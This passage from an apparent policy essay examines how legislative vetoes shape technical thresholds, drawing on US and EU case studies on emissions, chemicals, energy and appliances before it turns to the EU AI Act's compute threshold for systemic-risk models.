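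Bawn (1995), in *Political Control Versus Expertise*, treats the design of agency procedures as a trade-off between legislators' uncertainty about what an agency wants and their uncertainty about what a policy will do. Tight control makes the agency's choices more predictable but leaves it less free to act on what it knows. Legislators should therefore allow more independence when the technical questions are harder, and less when they have more reason to distrust the agency. Both worries are serious for AI thresholds, so the argument does not clearly favor a strong or a weak veto.

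Legislators also have to find out which thresholds deserve their attention. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish "police patrols", in which members look for problems themselves, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for citizens and interest groups to complain. Waiting takes less effort and directs members toward matters that somebody cares about. The European Parliament uses fire alarms when it relies on stakeholders to spot problems in financial standards.

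Members will probably hear more about AI thresholds that cover too much than about those that cover too little. A developer just above a proposed threshold will know about the proposal, but someone whom an exempt model might harm may not know the model exists.

### Where the model fits AI badly

The example measures thresholds in powers of ten, so it treats the steps from 25 to 26 and from 26 to 27 as equal. But members may care more about how many models the law covers. Since so few of the models in Epoch AI's 2025 estimates were above 10²⁶ FLOP, the first step would have produced almost all the exemptions. A member willing to accept 26 might then have seen little reason to resist 27, and one who wanted most of those models covered would have rejected both. The formula needs a scale on which equal distances matter equally to members, and nobody has agreed on one for compute.

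A single scale may not be enough to describe a proposal, because rule-makers can also change the metric, add exemptions or cover some smaller models by other criteria. Suppose the Commission proposed 27 but also covered any model that failed a test for dangerous biological knowledge. A member who preferred 25.5 might like that better than a threshold of 26 alone. When there are two or more things to bargain over, there is usually no single way to order the members and no single pivotal voter. The rule-maker can look for a combination that attracts a majority, but opponents can often find another that would beat it.

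An unchanged threshold can also become less attractive over time. Training compute at the frontier has been growing about fourfold a year, or 0.6 on this scale. Suppose everyone's preferred threshold rises at that rate. After a year, the pivotal voter in the simple-majority example prefers 26.1, and the limit is 2 × 26.1 − 25 = 27.2. The rule-maker now wants 27.6, which is much closer to the limit than its preferred threshold was before. After about 20 months, the limit and the rule-maker's preferred threshold are both 28, so the pivotal voter will accept what the rule-maker wants rather than keep the old threshold. A rule-maker could therefore gain by delaying its proposal.

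A government setting its first threshold starts from the opposite position, because rejecting the rule leaves every model unregulated. If having no rule is equivalent to a threshold of 28, and the pivotal voter prefers 27, an agency that wants 25 can get only 26.

Nobody knows these positions precisely. Few legislators have a preferred number of FLOP, and many will take their view from a party or a group they trust. Even experts cannot say exactly which abilities a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP will have. The rule-maker therefore has to guess, and will sometimes propose a threshold that is vetoed or concede more than it needed to.

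The model also ends after one vote. This is fairly realistic in the US, where an agency may not reissue a rule that is substantially the same as the rejected one. In the EU, the Commission can propose another number, so members of the European Parliament might reject 26 hoping to get 25.5 next time. That should give them more bargaining power than the formula implies, provided they are willing to keep the old threshold while they wait.

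### Evidence that rule-makers anticipate vetoes

The best data come from the American states, because their legislatures' powers differ so much. For a conference paper, *The Gift of Gridlock*, Boushey and McGrath (2015) collected 168,430 proposed and 157,780 adopted rules from 1994 to 2010. They left out Texas, which had too many rules to collect with their method. They compared each state with itself as party control changed, adjusting for factors such as the number of laws it passed and the size of its workforce.

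Agencies proposed about 8 percent more rules when different parties controlled the governorship and at least one chamber than when one party controlled everything. Most of this increase came from split legislatures, where each party held one chamber and agencies proposed about 14 percent more rules and adopted 11 percent more. Boushey and McGrath suggest that an agency can exploit such a split because it needs only one friendly chamber to stop the legislature from passing a law against its rule.

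If so, a veto that doesn't require a new law should reduce the effect, and that is what they found. In states whose legislatures had weak powers of review, a split legislature was associated with nearly 18 percent more proposed rules. Where legislatures could veto or suspend rules, the increase was only about a third as large, and the number of adopted rules did not detectably increase.

The states with strong vetoes may differ from the others in ways that Boushey and McGrath did not measure. Their measure of veto power stayed the same throughout the period, so they could not study what happened when a state gained or lost a veto. They also counted rules and the sections of state code that each rule changed, so an agency that moved a threshold from 27 to 26 to avoid a veto would look the same in their data as one that had wanted 26 all along. The results are good evidence that agencies pay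 attention to vetoes, but much weaker evidence about how vetoes affect particular thresholds.

Boushey and McGrath cite surveys of state officials that support the same conclusion. Officials were most sensitive to elected politicians' preferences where legislatures had strong powers to review rules.

At the federal level, *Congress and Administrative Policymaking* (Acs 2019) compared a model in which Congress can veto an agency's policy with one in which it cannot. The veto model performed better, and Acs found consistent signs of congressional influence, even over actions the President endorsed. This suggests that agencies have less freedom than the two-thirds vote needed to override a presidential veto would imply. An agency may compromise on its preferred threshold to avoid trouble over its budget or at hearings.

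The number of vetoes is harder to interpret. *Unpacking State Legislative Vetoes* (Clinger and Seifter 2023) reports that North Carolina's rule review committee vetoed nearly 200 rules in two years, while New Jersey and Ohio each used their vetoes once in about 25 years. Agencies in New Jersey and Ohio may have been better at predicting what legislators would accept, or legislators there may have cared less. North Carolina's figure is hard to explain with the basic model, in which a well-informed agency's rules are never vetoed. Either its agencies kept misjudging the committee or they sometimes had reason to propose rules they expected it to veto.

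In the EU, parliamentary committees withdrew two objections after the Commission promised changes. This is direct evidence of bargaining, but changes made before anyone complains leave little trace. Kaeding and Stack point out that Congress also rarely used its legislative vetoes in the nearly 50 years before *Chadha*.

### The REINS proposals

Some Republicans want to reverse the American default with the REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny), under which major rules would have no effect unless Congress enacted a joint resolution approving them (Congressional Record, 2023). A threshold that decided which AI developers had to pay for expensive safety work could easily have the $100 million annual economic effect that makes a rule major.

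In the compute example, the President's support would no longer be enough for the agency to set the threshold at 27. The agency would need majorities in both houses, and if the middle member of each preferred 25.5, it could set the threshold no higher than 26. If the middle member of either house preferred 25 or less, the agency could not raise the threshold at all. The effort of arranging a vote would lower the limit further, especially for a minor update that no member cared much about.

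According to the 2023 bill, compulsory votes would make Congress "truly accountable to the American people" and lead it to write more careful laws. The AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, replied that the bill would let politics replace scientific judgment. It also objected to the deadline of 70 legislative days for approval. That deadline could matter as much as members' opinions of a rule, because Congress might run out of time to approve a threshold that most members would have accepted.

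Members have introduced versions of the REINS Act in every Congress since 2009, according to Ballotpedia's *House Judiciary's budget reconciliation bill considers REINS Act provisions*. The House has passed several, including one in 2023 by 221 to 210, but the Senate has never passed one. In February 2025 senators voted 53 to 47, along party lines, for a budget amendment that created a reserve fund for the Act, according to Axios' *GOP faces tough road for rule-busting REINS Act* (2025). That vote did not change how Congress reviews rules.

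House Republicans then put REINS provisions into that year's large budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the final bill did not include them. E&E News' *GOP renews deregulation push despite megalaw loss* described a separate bill as one that could pass the House but was unlikely to get the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster.

U.S. Congress' *H.R. 6971* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would extend the approval requirement to major executive orders. By June it had only been referred to committees, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats have mostly opposed the idea, although in the next Congress it would let them block the Trump administration's major rules, including ones that weaken regulation. The President could veto the bill.

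Clinger and Seifter counted six states that already require the legislature to ratify rules, through expiry dates or comparable limits. Florida has required ratification of costly rules since 2010. A 2015 review in the Florida Bar Journal found that ratification had become routine and that few rules had needed it. The John Locke Foundation's *Florida rules throttle has been working since 2010* (2018) quotes the review with approval.

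That could mean that Florida's agencies seldom wanted to issue expensive rules, or that they kept costs down to avoid needing the legislature's approval. Agencies are likely to keep costs down for this reason when a cost figure determines whether they need approval. A rule-maker might choose a higher compute threshold just to bring the estimated cost of its rule below that figure. Florida has since made its system stricter. Under the Florida Legislature's *Administrative Procedures* (2025), agencies must withdraw certain rules if the legislature does not ratify them in its next session.

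### Committee vetoes and the Wisconsin ruling

Many states let a committee much smaller than the full legislature decide. Ballotpedia's *34 states require legislative review of all or some executive agency regulations* (2026) covers many kinds of review, some of them purely advisory. Clinger and Seifter count only vetoes that let legislators stop a rule without passing an ordinary law, and in 2023 they found them in 24 states. In 18 of these, a committee held some or all of the power.

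Where a committee can veto a rule by itself, the pivotal voter is a committee member, whose preferred threshold may be far from the middle legislator's. In Iowa and South Dakota, four members of a six-member committee are enough for a veto. Alabama reserves only four of 21 seats for the minority party, so the majority can easily act alone. Connecticut, Illinois and Montana divide their committees evenly between the parties, so a veto usually needs support from both. Most states also use committees that specialize in reviewing rules rather than in the subject of the rule, so the same committee might review a building standard one week and a compute threshold the next.

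Congress had a similar experience before *Chadha*. Its vetoes delayed agency decisions and transferred administrative power to more than 200 committees and subcommittees, according to *The congressional veto* (Gilmour, 1982).

Wisconsin's committee was unusually powerful. It had ten members and could act by a majority of those present once it had a quorum, so as few as four legislators, 3 percent of the legislature, could stop a rule. The committee could delay or object to a proposed rule, and it could suspend a rule already in force any number of times. From 2017 it could also make an "indefinite" objection, which kept a rule from taking effect unless the legislature passed a bill to authorize it. Four legislators could therefore block a rule for as long as the legislature did nothing, whereas inaction would otherwise have let the rule take effect.

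In September 2023 the committee used that power against an update to the state's commercial building code, which covers matters such as fire safety and accessibility. Its reasons included an inadequate analysis of the economic effects. The legislature never passed a bill to authorize the update, and almost two years later the old code was still in force. The committee also held up a ban on conversion therapy, which tries to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity, for about three years in total.

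In *Tony Evers v. Howard Marklein* (2025), the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down all five statutory provisions behind these powers. Four justices formed the majority, two dissented, and Justice Brian Hagedorn agreed only in part. The majority adopted the reasoning of *Chadha*, so both houses must pass any measure that blocks a rule, even briefly, and present it to the governor. The court overruled a 1992 decision that had allowed temporary suspensions, along with the part of a 2020 decision that relied on it.

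Hagedorn would have decided the case narrowly. He thought the majority's opinion raised "more questions than it answers" about the constitutional status of agency rules. One obvious question is why blocking a rule counts as lawmaking if an agency can issue the rule without passing a law. The majority did not consider whether agency rulemaking was itself constitutional, because neither side had asked it to.

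The ruling changed the pivotal voter when Wisconsin's governor supports an agency's rule. Opponents now need enough votes in both houses to override a veto, whereas four committee members used to be enough to block the rule. Grosz (2025) explains in *Evers v. Marklein II*, a summary for legislators, that the legislature can still narrow agencies' powers by passing laws and can challenge rules in court. Grosz adds that the court's reasoning about pauses might also apply to other legislative committees, which had up to 60 days to review a rule before it reached the joint committee.

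Governor Tony Evers took that view in August 2025 and told agencies they did not have to wait for those committees. Agencies sent 27 rules for publication, including some that Republicans had stalled for years, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Evers Wins Another Battle Over Agency Rulemaking* (2026). Legislative leaders ordered the state's publishing office to hold back any rule that the committees had not finished reviewing, and Evers sued. In May 2026 a county judge ruled for him, finding that a pause by these committees would also be unconstitutional.

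## Votes on particular technical standards

Rule-makers sometimes misjudge a chamber or decide to risk a dispute over a threshold, and members then have to give their reasons in public. This doesn't happen in the simple model of bargaining over a threshold, where a well-informed rule-maker never proposes a number that will lose a vote. Six such disputes, four in the European Parliament and two in the US Congress, show how members' reasons compared with what experts had advised.

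### Diesel exhaust, 2016

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. An EU law of 2007 set a limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer for new diesel cars, but regulators checked it only in a laboratory. On the road, the first cars built to that standard typically emitted three to seven times the limit. The Commission therefore developed a road test with portable equipment attached to the car. Because this equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, the road limit is the legal limit multiplied by a "conformity factor". A factor of 1.5, for example, gives a road limit of 120 mg/km.

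The Commission's in-house scientists estimated in October 2015 that portable equipment added up to 30 percent to the uncertainty of a measurement, which would justify a factor of 1.3. In *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty*, Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues (2018) explain that 10 points came from the accuracy the rules required of the instruments and 20 from drift, because a portable analyzer's readings can wander during a test of about two hours. A laboratory mostly avoids this by analyzing the collected gas once, right after calibration.

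The Commission wanted a factor of 1.6 at first and 1.2 later, but needed national officials' approval. The European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting of the Technical Committee* (2015) record that Denmark wanted 1.4 and then 1.18, while Italy thought about 3 was appropriate for the first stage but would accept 2.5. The chairman proposed 2.1 followed by 1.5, which most governments still found too strict.

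They then accepted a revised text with the same two numbers, which allowed new diesel models to emit 168 mg/km on the road from 2017 and 120 mg/km from 2020. The text described the second number as 1.0 plus a measurement tolerance of 0.5, which the Commission would review every year. It also kept manufacturers' emission-control strategies confidential.

There is a technical case for 0.5 instead of 0.3. Giechaskiel and colleagues, all Commission staff, point out that the first estimate covered only engines of 1.2 to 3.0 liters and assumed that drift built up gradually. A larger engine, or an analyzer that drifted from the start, could produce a bigger error. However, the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) concluded that governments and carmakers had obtained more lenient factors "without technical justification". Most of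 the experts who testified to the inquiry thought 2.1 was unnecessarily high, since many cars already on sale could have met a factor of about 1.5.

The Parliament's environment committee moved to block the draft. It argued that the factors amounted to a blanket exemption from a limit the legislature had set, according to the European Parliament's *Emissions from light passenger and commercial vehicles (Euro 6)*. On February 3, 2016, 317 members voted for the veto and 323 against, with 61 abstentions. A veto needed 376 votes, according to Air Quality News' *MEPs reject a move to veto the proposed RDE test procedure* (2016), but this one would also have failed under a simple majority rule. It would have passed with 378 votes if everyone who abstained had supported it.

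Some members may have accepted the factors to get the road test. A veto would have left the test without an enforceable limit until the Commission and the national officials agreed on another limit, and they had only just managed to agree on this one.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid then sued. In December 2018 the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled that the 80 mg limit was an essential element of the law, so the Commission had no power to change it through conformity factors. The court's press release, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018), reports that the court annulled the factors but kept them in force temporarily to avoid legal uncertainty. The Commission responded by asking the legislature to put the factors into an ordinary law. In January 2022 the Court of Justice, the higher court, overturned the judgment because the regulation did not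 directly concern the cities, so they had no right to sue. *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) shows that the higher court did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

Meanwhile, the annual reviews lowered the second factor. By 2017, better equipment had reduced the estimated margin to between 0.24 and 0.43, and the factor fell from 1.5 to 1.43. It fell again, to 1.10, under the later Euro 6e rules, according to the clean-transport research group ICCT (2022). DieselNet's *EU TCMV approves Euro 6e amendments* links that cut to a 2021 report by the Commission's scientists. The 1.10 factor makes the road limit 88 mg/km, below the 96 mg/km the Commission had originally proposed for the second stage. Governments had accepted the review clause as part of a lenient compromise, but it eventually did much of what the failed veto was meant to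 do.

### Endocrine disruptors, 2017

Endocrine disruptors are substances that interfere with hormones. Under the EU's 2009 pesticides law, regulators may not approve an active substance that disrupts the hormones of non-target organisms (those it is not meant to kill) unless those organisms' exposure to it is negligible. The law gave the Commission until December 2013 to set the scientific criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors, and so for deciding which pesticides the ban covers.

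In 2013, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) endorsed a World Health Organization definition of an endocrine disruptor with three parts: a harmful effect, activity in the hormone system, and a plausible link between the two. EFSA also advised regulators to consider how likely people were to be exposed to a harmful dose. Apricot stones, for instance, contain a toxic chemical, but most people don't eat them. The legislature had already settled much of the question of whether to consider exposure by writing a ban into the law, so the Commission mainly still had to decide what counted as a disruptor.

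The Commission missed its deadline, and in December 2015 the General Court ruled, in a case about biocides (products such as disinfectants and rat poisons), that the delay was unlawful. The draft the Commission finally put to a vote in 2017 followed the WHO definition but added an exemption. Some insecticides work by disrupting insects' hormones, for example to stop the insects from molting. For a pesticide designed to attack invertebrates in this way, assessors would have had to ignore its hormonal effects on other organisms in the target's phylum, which for insects includes spiders and crabs.

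National officials approved the draft in July 2017, with three countries voting against and four abstaining. The Council did not oppose it, according to *EU's Efforts to regulate Endocrine Disruptors (EDCs)* by PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides.

On October 4, 2017, the European Parliament vetoed a draft Commission regulation on criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors by 389 votes to 235, with 70 abstentions, 13 votes more than it needed. The Parliament's *Identifying endocrine disruptors* gives the reason as the draft's exemption for pesticides designed to disrupt endocrine systems. In the *Motion for a resolution on the draft Commission regulation* (2017), members argued that such a substance is still an endocrine disruptor even if that is its intended purpose. They also quoted the Commission's acknowledgment to national officials that the exemption would keep the ban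 on endocrine disruptors from applying to these pesticides. This acknowledgment weakened the Commission's position because the General Court had said that the criteria must rest on scientific data alone and could not be used to reopen the balance the legislature had struck between farming, trade and health.

The Parliament's legal service reportedly agreed that the Commission had exceeded its mandate (Food Packaging Forum, 2017). Only the legislature could change the law, even if the Commission could argue that banning every insecticide of this type made little sense.

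Members had two other scientific complaints, both about how much evidence regulators should need before acting. The draft had no category for "suspected" disruptors, although EU rules on chemicals that may cause cancer have one. It also did not explicitly allow "read-across", the use of test results from one chemical to assess a similar, untested one.

The Commission dropped the exemption, and national officials approved a new draft in December 2017. Neither the Parliament nor the Council objected. The criteria took effect in May 2018 and have applied to pesticide applications since November 2018, according to the European Commission's *Revised draft criteria published*. The new criteria still had no category for suspected disruptors, so the exemption had probably decided the vote. The criteria were already almost four years late, and the veto delayed them by only several more months.

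### Gas and nuclear power, 2022

The EU's taxonomy is a list of economic activities that investors may describe as environmentally sustainable. The taxonomy law leaves the technical conditions to the Commission. For electricity, an expert group proposed a limit of 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Carbon dioxide equivalent expresses other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The limit covered life-cycle emissions, including methane leaks from wells and pipelines.

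In March 2022 the Commission adopted a delegated act that kept the 100 g limit but gave gas plants an alternative. A plant that received its construction permit by the end of 2030 could qualify with direct emissions below 270 g if it also met other conditions, such as replacing a more polluting plant and switching to low-carbon gases by the end of 2035. The 270 g limit counts only emissions from the plant itself, which makes the real gap between the two limits larger than 170 g.

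A plant above 270 g could still qualify if its emissions averaged no more than 550 kg a year for each kilowatt of capacity over 20 years. An efficient gas plant might emit 350 g/kWh. It could stay within that budget by running at full power for about 1,570 hours a year, or 18 percent of the time:

550,000 g ÷ 350 g/kWh ≈ 1,570 kWh per kW of capacity.

This makes some sense for plants that only back up wind and solar power, but it uses a different idea of sustainability from the one behind the experts' limit.

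The Platform on Sustainable Finance, the Commission's advisory group on the taxonomy, opposed the weaker conditions for gas. It also doubted that nuclear power met the requirement to avoid significant environmental harm, partly because of its waste. In 2021, however, the Commission's in-house scientists had found no scientific evidence that nuclear power did more harm than other forms of generation already in the taxonomy. Legislators who wanted to follow the experts therefore had fairly clear advice on gas but conflicting advice on nuclear power, and could vote only on both together.

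The objection failed on July 6, 2022, receiving 278 of the 353 votes it needed, with 328 against and 33 abstentions. Its supporters thought the act would mislead investors and, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, prolong dependence on Russian gas. The act's defenders replied that countries giving up coal would need gas and nuclear power during the transition.

The act has applied since January 2023. Austria challenged it, and in September 2025 the General Court dismissed the case, finding that the Commission had acted within its powers and could treat both energy sources as contributing to climate goals under certain conditions. Because courts leave the Commission considerable room for judgment on technical questions, the ruling establishes that the 270 g limit is lawful, but not that it is the limit climate science best supports.

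### Nanoparticles in food, 2024

EU law requires food labels to use the word "nano" for any ingredient in the form of an "engineered nanomaterial". Nanoparticles are less than 100 nanometers across, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Powders usually contain particles of many sizes, so a definition needs to specify how many must be that small. The existing definition did not, and the Commission had the power to adapt it to scientific progress.

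EFSA had suggested a low threshold for food, "e.g. 10 %", because of uncertainty about safety. In 2023 the French food safety agency, ANSES, wrote that the 50 percent threshold in the EU's general definition of nanomaterials had no sound scientific basis and recommended a lower threshold.

The Commission nevertheless chose 50 percent in a delegated act of March 2024. The European Commission (2023) explained in a draft that it wanted a more objective definition and took the technical parts from the general one. It had discussed the subject with national experts at four meetings. Using the same definition in different laws has some merit, since a manufacturer can test a material once. But an ingredient in which 30 percent of the particles were nanoparticles would have needed a label at EFSA's suggested threshold but not at the Commission's.

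The Commission expected its act to affect very few materials. Members of the European Parliament disagreed, and their *Motion for a resolution on the Commission delegated regulation* (2024) cited an ANSES list of 37 nano-substances used in more than 900 food products. It also gave the example of iron oxide, a food coloring that may contain nanoparticles below the 50 percent threshold. French inspectors already used a 10 percent threshold, so it was evidently feasible to measure such a low share.

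The Parliament objected on April 24, 2024, by 388 votes to 188, with 47 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)*, Social Democrats supported the objection by 124 to 1, Greens by 67 to 0, and the liberal Renew group by 76 to 18. The center-right European People's Party opposed it by 129 to 17, and the European Conservatives and Reformists split almost evenly. French members supported the objection by 62 to 3, and German members by 42 to 38. ANSES's work may have influenced the French vote, but France also had few members in the European People's Party.

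The objection stopped the act and left the older definition in place. The European Parliament's official minutes, *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)* (2024), record that the motion passed with the required majority of all members. At least one online tracker of EU legislation must therefore be wrong to list the act as in force.

In March 2014 the Parliament had objected to a similar definition with the same 50 percent threshold and asked the Commission for a new one that took account of its position. Ten years later the Commission proposed 50 percent again, and the Parliament objected again. The American bar on reissuing similar rules might have prevented the second proposal, but the Parliament could only object to it.

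The scientific case against a 50 percent threshold was stronger than the case for exactly 10 percent. EFSA offered 10 percent as an example of a cautious threshold, and neither it nor the members identified a level at which harm begins. The members objected to how the Commission treated uncertainty. They argued that if nobody knows how much risk a material poses, a low threshold at least lets consumers know that it is there.

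### Appliance efficiency, 2025

Congress requires the US Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for many appliances. The department must choose the greatest improvement that is technologically feasible and economically justified, so its own engineers and economists do most of the expert work.

In December 2024 the department issued a standard for tankless gas water heaters, which heat water as it flows through them. The standard would have raised the minimum energy factor, roughly the share of the fuel's energy that reaches the water, from 0.81 to 0.91 for medium-use models and 0.93 for high-use ones. A heater at 0.91 needs about 11 percent less gas than one at 0.81 to supply the same hot water (0.81 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.89).

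Only a condensing heater, which recovers heat from its exhaust, can reach 0.91. Condensing heaters cost more and can need different vents. Opponents said the standard would remove cheaper heaters from the market and leave households with less choice. Rinnai, which made non-condensing heaters in Georgia, also opposed it. The department's analysis found that, on average, the savings justified the purchase and installation costs. A household that uses little hot water could still lose money, and how much that should matter can't be decided from an average.

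The House voted 221 to 198 to cancel the standard, and the Senate voted 53 to 44, largely along party lines. President Trump signed the resolution in May 2025. He also signed resolutions canceling the department's standards for walk-in coolers and freezers and for commercial refrigerators, and a fourth rule on certification and labeling.

The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* shows that the department issued all three efficiency standards under deadlines in a 2022 court-approved agreement with an environmental group. The standards are therefore poor examples of the "midnight rules", rushed out in an outgoing administration's last months, that supporters of the Congressional Review Act often say it guards against. In all, five of the 22 rules that Congress cancelled in 2025 had a deadline imposed by litigation. An agency that misses deadlines for years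 may therefore publish a rule just when a new Congress can most easily cancel it.

The old minimum of 0.81 stayed in force. The department must still review its standards periodically and cannot legally weaken them. But non-condensing heaters cannot greatly exceed 0.81, so any substantially higher standard would again require condensing technology. Opponents could then argue that the new standard was substantially the same as the cancelled one.

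### Mercury from power plants, 2026

Coal contains mercury, which can damage the developing brain. In 2012 the EPA limited mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, with a weaker mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. In 2024 it cut the lignite limit from 4.0 to 1.2 pounds of mercury per trillion British thermal units of heat, the same as for other coal plants. It also cut the limit on particles, which it uses to control other toxic metals, from 0.030 to 0.010 pounds per million British thermal units.

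The EPA based these changes mainly on a review of pollution controls, which found that plants could reduce emissions at a cost it considered reasonable. The agency did not withdraw its 2020 finding that the remaining health risk was acceptable. The technical evidence therefore supported the claim that plants could meet the lower limits, but whether the extra protection was worth the cost was still partly a political question.

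The Trump administration repealed the update in February 2026. The repeal left the 2012 limits in place, so the dispute was about how strict the standard should be. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, introduced a resolution to disapprove the repeal and bring back the 2024 limits. On June 3 the Senate voted 53 to 46 against taking it up. Davidson reports that every Democrat who voted supported the resolution and every Republican opposed it.

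The repeal therefore stood. Whitehouse has used the Act repeatedly against the administration's rules, though Trump could veto any resolution that passed.

### What the objectors were arguing about

Opponents can argue that a rule-maker exceeded its mandate, misread the science, or gave too much or too little weight to a cost or risk. They may also want to help their party or an industry. The six disputes mixed these motives, so the middle column of the table is a judgment about which public argument mattered most.

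| Threshold | Objectors' main argument | Who was closer to the expert advice | Did the veto succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel NOx | Mandate | Objectors | No |
| Endocrine disruptors | Mandate and science | Objectors, on the exemption | Yes |
| Gas and nuclear power | Costs and risks | Objectors on gas; experts disagreed on nuclear power | No |
| Nanoparticles | Science | Objectors | Yes |
| Water heaters | Costs and risks | The department | Yes |
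| Mercury | Costs and risks | Objectors, on what plants could achieve | No |

Members accused the Commission of exceeding its mandate in all four European cases, though this was not always their main complaint. For diesel and endocrine disruptors they had little choice, because the older procedure allowed a veto only on legal grounds. Even so, the General Court accepted a version of the argument for diesel, in a judgment that was later set aside. It rejected the argument for gas and nuclear power.

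In the diesel dispute, the first limit for road tests exceeded the legal limit by 88 mg/km, and measurement uncertainty explains less than half of that gap. The scientists' original estimate of uncertainty would account for 24 mg/km, and the more cautious margin for another 16. The remaining 48 mg/km gave manufacturers time to adapt. Carmakers may well have needed some time, but an expert on gas analyzers could not decide how many years of extra pollution that justified.

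The votes on water heaters and mercury raised a similar question about how to balance costs and benefits. Legislators have a good claim to answer it, as the UK Parliament did when it overrode expert advice on nitrous oxide. But American resolutions contain no reasons, so it is hard to tell whether members compared the costs and benefits.

Party strongly predicts votes in both the US and the EU, but party loyalty is hard to separate from sincere belief. Republicans cancelled a Democratic administration's stricter standard for water heaters and protected a Republican administration's weaker one for mercury. Either loyalty or a preference for lighter regulation would explain both votes. A vote on a standard tightened by a Republican administration would be a better test. The nanoparticle vote also divided left from right, but the Commission is not a party government, and members of the European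 People's Party were not simply protecting a president of their own.

Industry had much of its influence on the diesel factors before members voted. The Parliament's inquiry found that more than half the participants in the working group on the road test came from carmakers and related industries. It accused them of delaying the work by reopening settled questions, and blamed their dominance partly on the Commission's lack of technical staff. Some of the experts advising the rule-maker therefore worked for companies that the threshold would regulate, which matters when judging a chamber's decision to overrule expert advice.

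Experts disagreed with the rule-maker at least as often as with the legislators. The Parliament sided with the experts against the Commission on endocrine disruptors and nanoparticles, but let the Commission depart from expert advice on diesel and gas. Congress cancelled the water-heater standard, which the department's technical analysis had supported, and the Senate let the EPA abandon limits that the agency's earlier analysis had supported. Only the water-heater vote fits the usual complaint that politicians veto what experts recommend.

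### Why six disputes cannot show what usually happens

This section covers six contested votes with good public records, mostly on environmental standards. Most delegated acts pass without an attempted veto. Disputes reach a vote because someone noticed a problem and had the allies to pursue it, and both are more likely when a respected agency has publicly disagreed with the rule-maker.

If members contest departures from expert advice more often than other thresholds, the disputes can make such departures look far more common than they are. Suppose rule-makers set 1,000 thresholds and follow expert advice on 900. If members contest 10 percent of the departures and 1 percent of the rest, there will be 10 disputes over departures and 9 others. Someone who studied only the disputes would find that rule-makers had departed from expert advice in 53 percent of cases, when the true figure was 10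 percent.

The bias could also run the other way. Rule-makers may have weakened many thresholds in private to satisfy an industry or a powerful committee, leaving nobody with both a reason and the means to object. The diesel factors could easily have been such a case. Members might have paid little attention to a multiplier in a testing regulation if the Volkswagen scandal had not broken a few weeks before the national officials met.

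The six cases show that a chamber can use a veto to enforce scientific advice, and that a rule-maker can present a political concession as a technical margin. They cannot show how often legislatures follow expert advice or whether vetoes improve thresholds on average. They also cannot show that the Parliament respects experts more than Congress does, because four votes in the Parliament and two in Congress are too few to compare, and the subjects differ.

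To measure how common this is, researchers would need a random sample of thresholds, including uncontested ones, and good records of how each number changed. The diesel minutes provide such a record for one regulation by listing what each government asked for. The inquiry complained that the working group had not always kept meaningful minutes and that another expert group on vehicle emissions had kept none.

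## The compute threshold in the EU AI Act

The European Parliament has vetoed rules on nanomaterials and endocrine disruptors, but it has not yet had to decide whether to veto a compute threshold for AI models. The original threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the 2024 AI Act still applies, and the Commission had apparently not proposed an update by early December 2026.

### Which models Article 51 covers

Under the EU AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) has some duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of a smaller group of models, those "with systemic risk", have additional duties. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them.

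The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains. This standard rises as the leading models improve, but the compute threshold does not rise with it. GPT-4, trained with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was among the most advanced models in 2023, the year the threshold dates from. A new model trained with that much compute would probably be well behind the leading models today, but the same presumption would apply to it.

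Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from some of the ordinary documentation duties, but not from any of these duties.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission, the developer can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The extra duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument.

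Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

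The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output.

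*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power to designate ESM3, a model for designing proteins. ESM3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. A compute threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary chatbots, so designation is the better tool for a small model with a specialized danger.

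### How the Commission can change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments to consider. It does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

Growth in training compute is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to keep or even lower it. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favors raising the threshold, because it compares models with each other. But someone worried about biological weapons might reasonably care more about what a model can do than about how it ranks against others.

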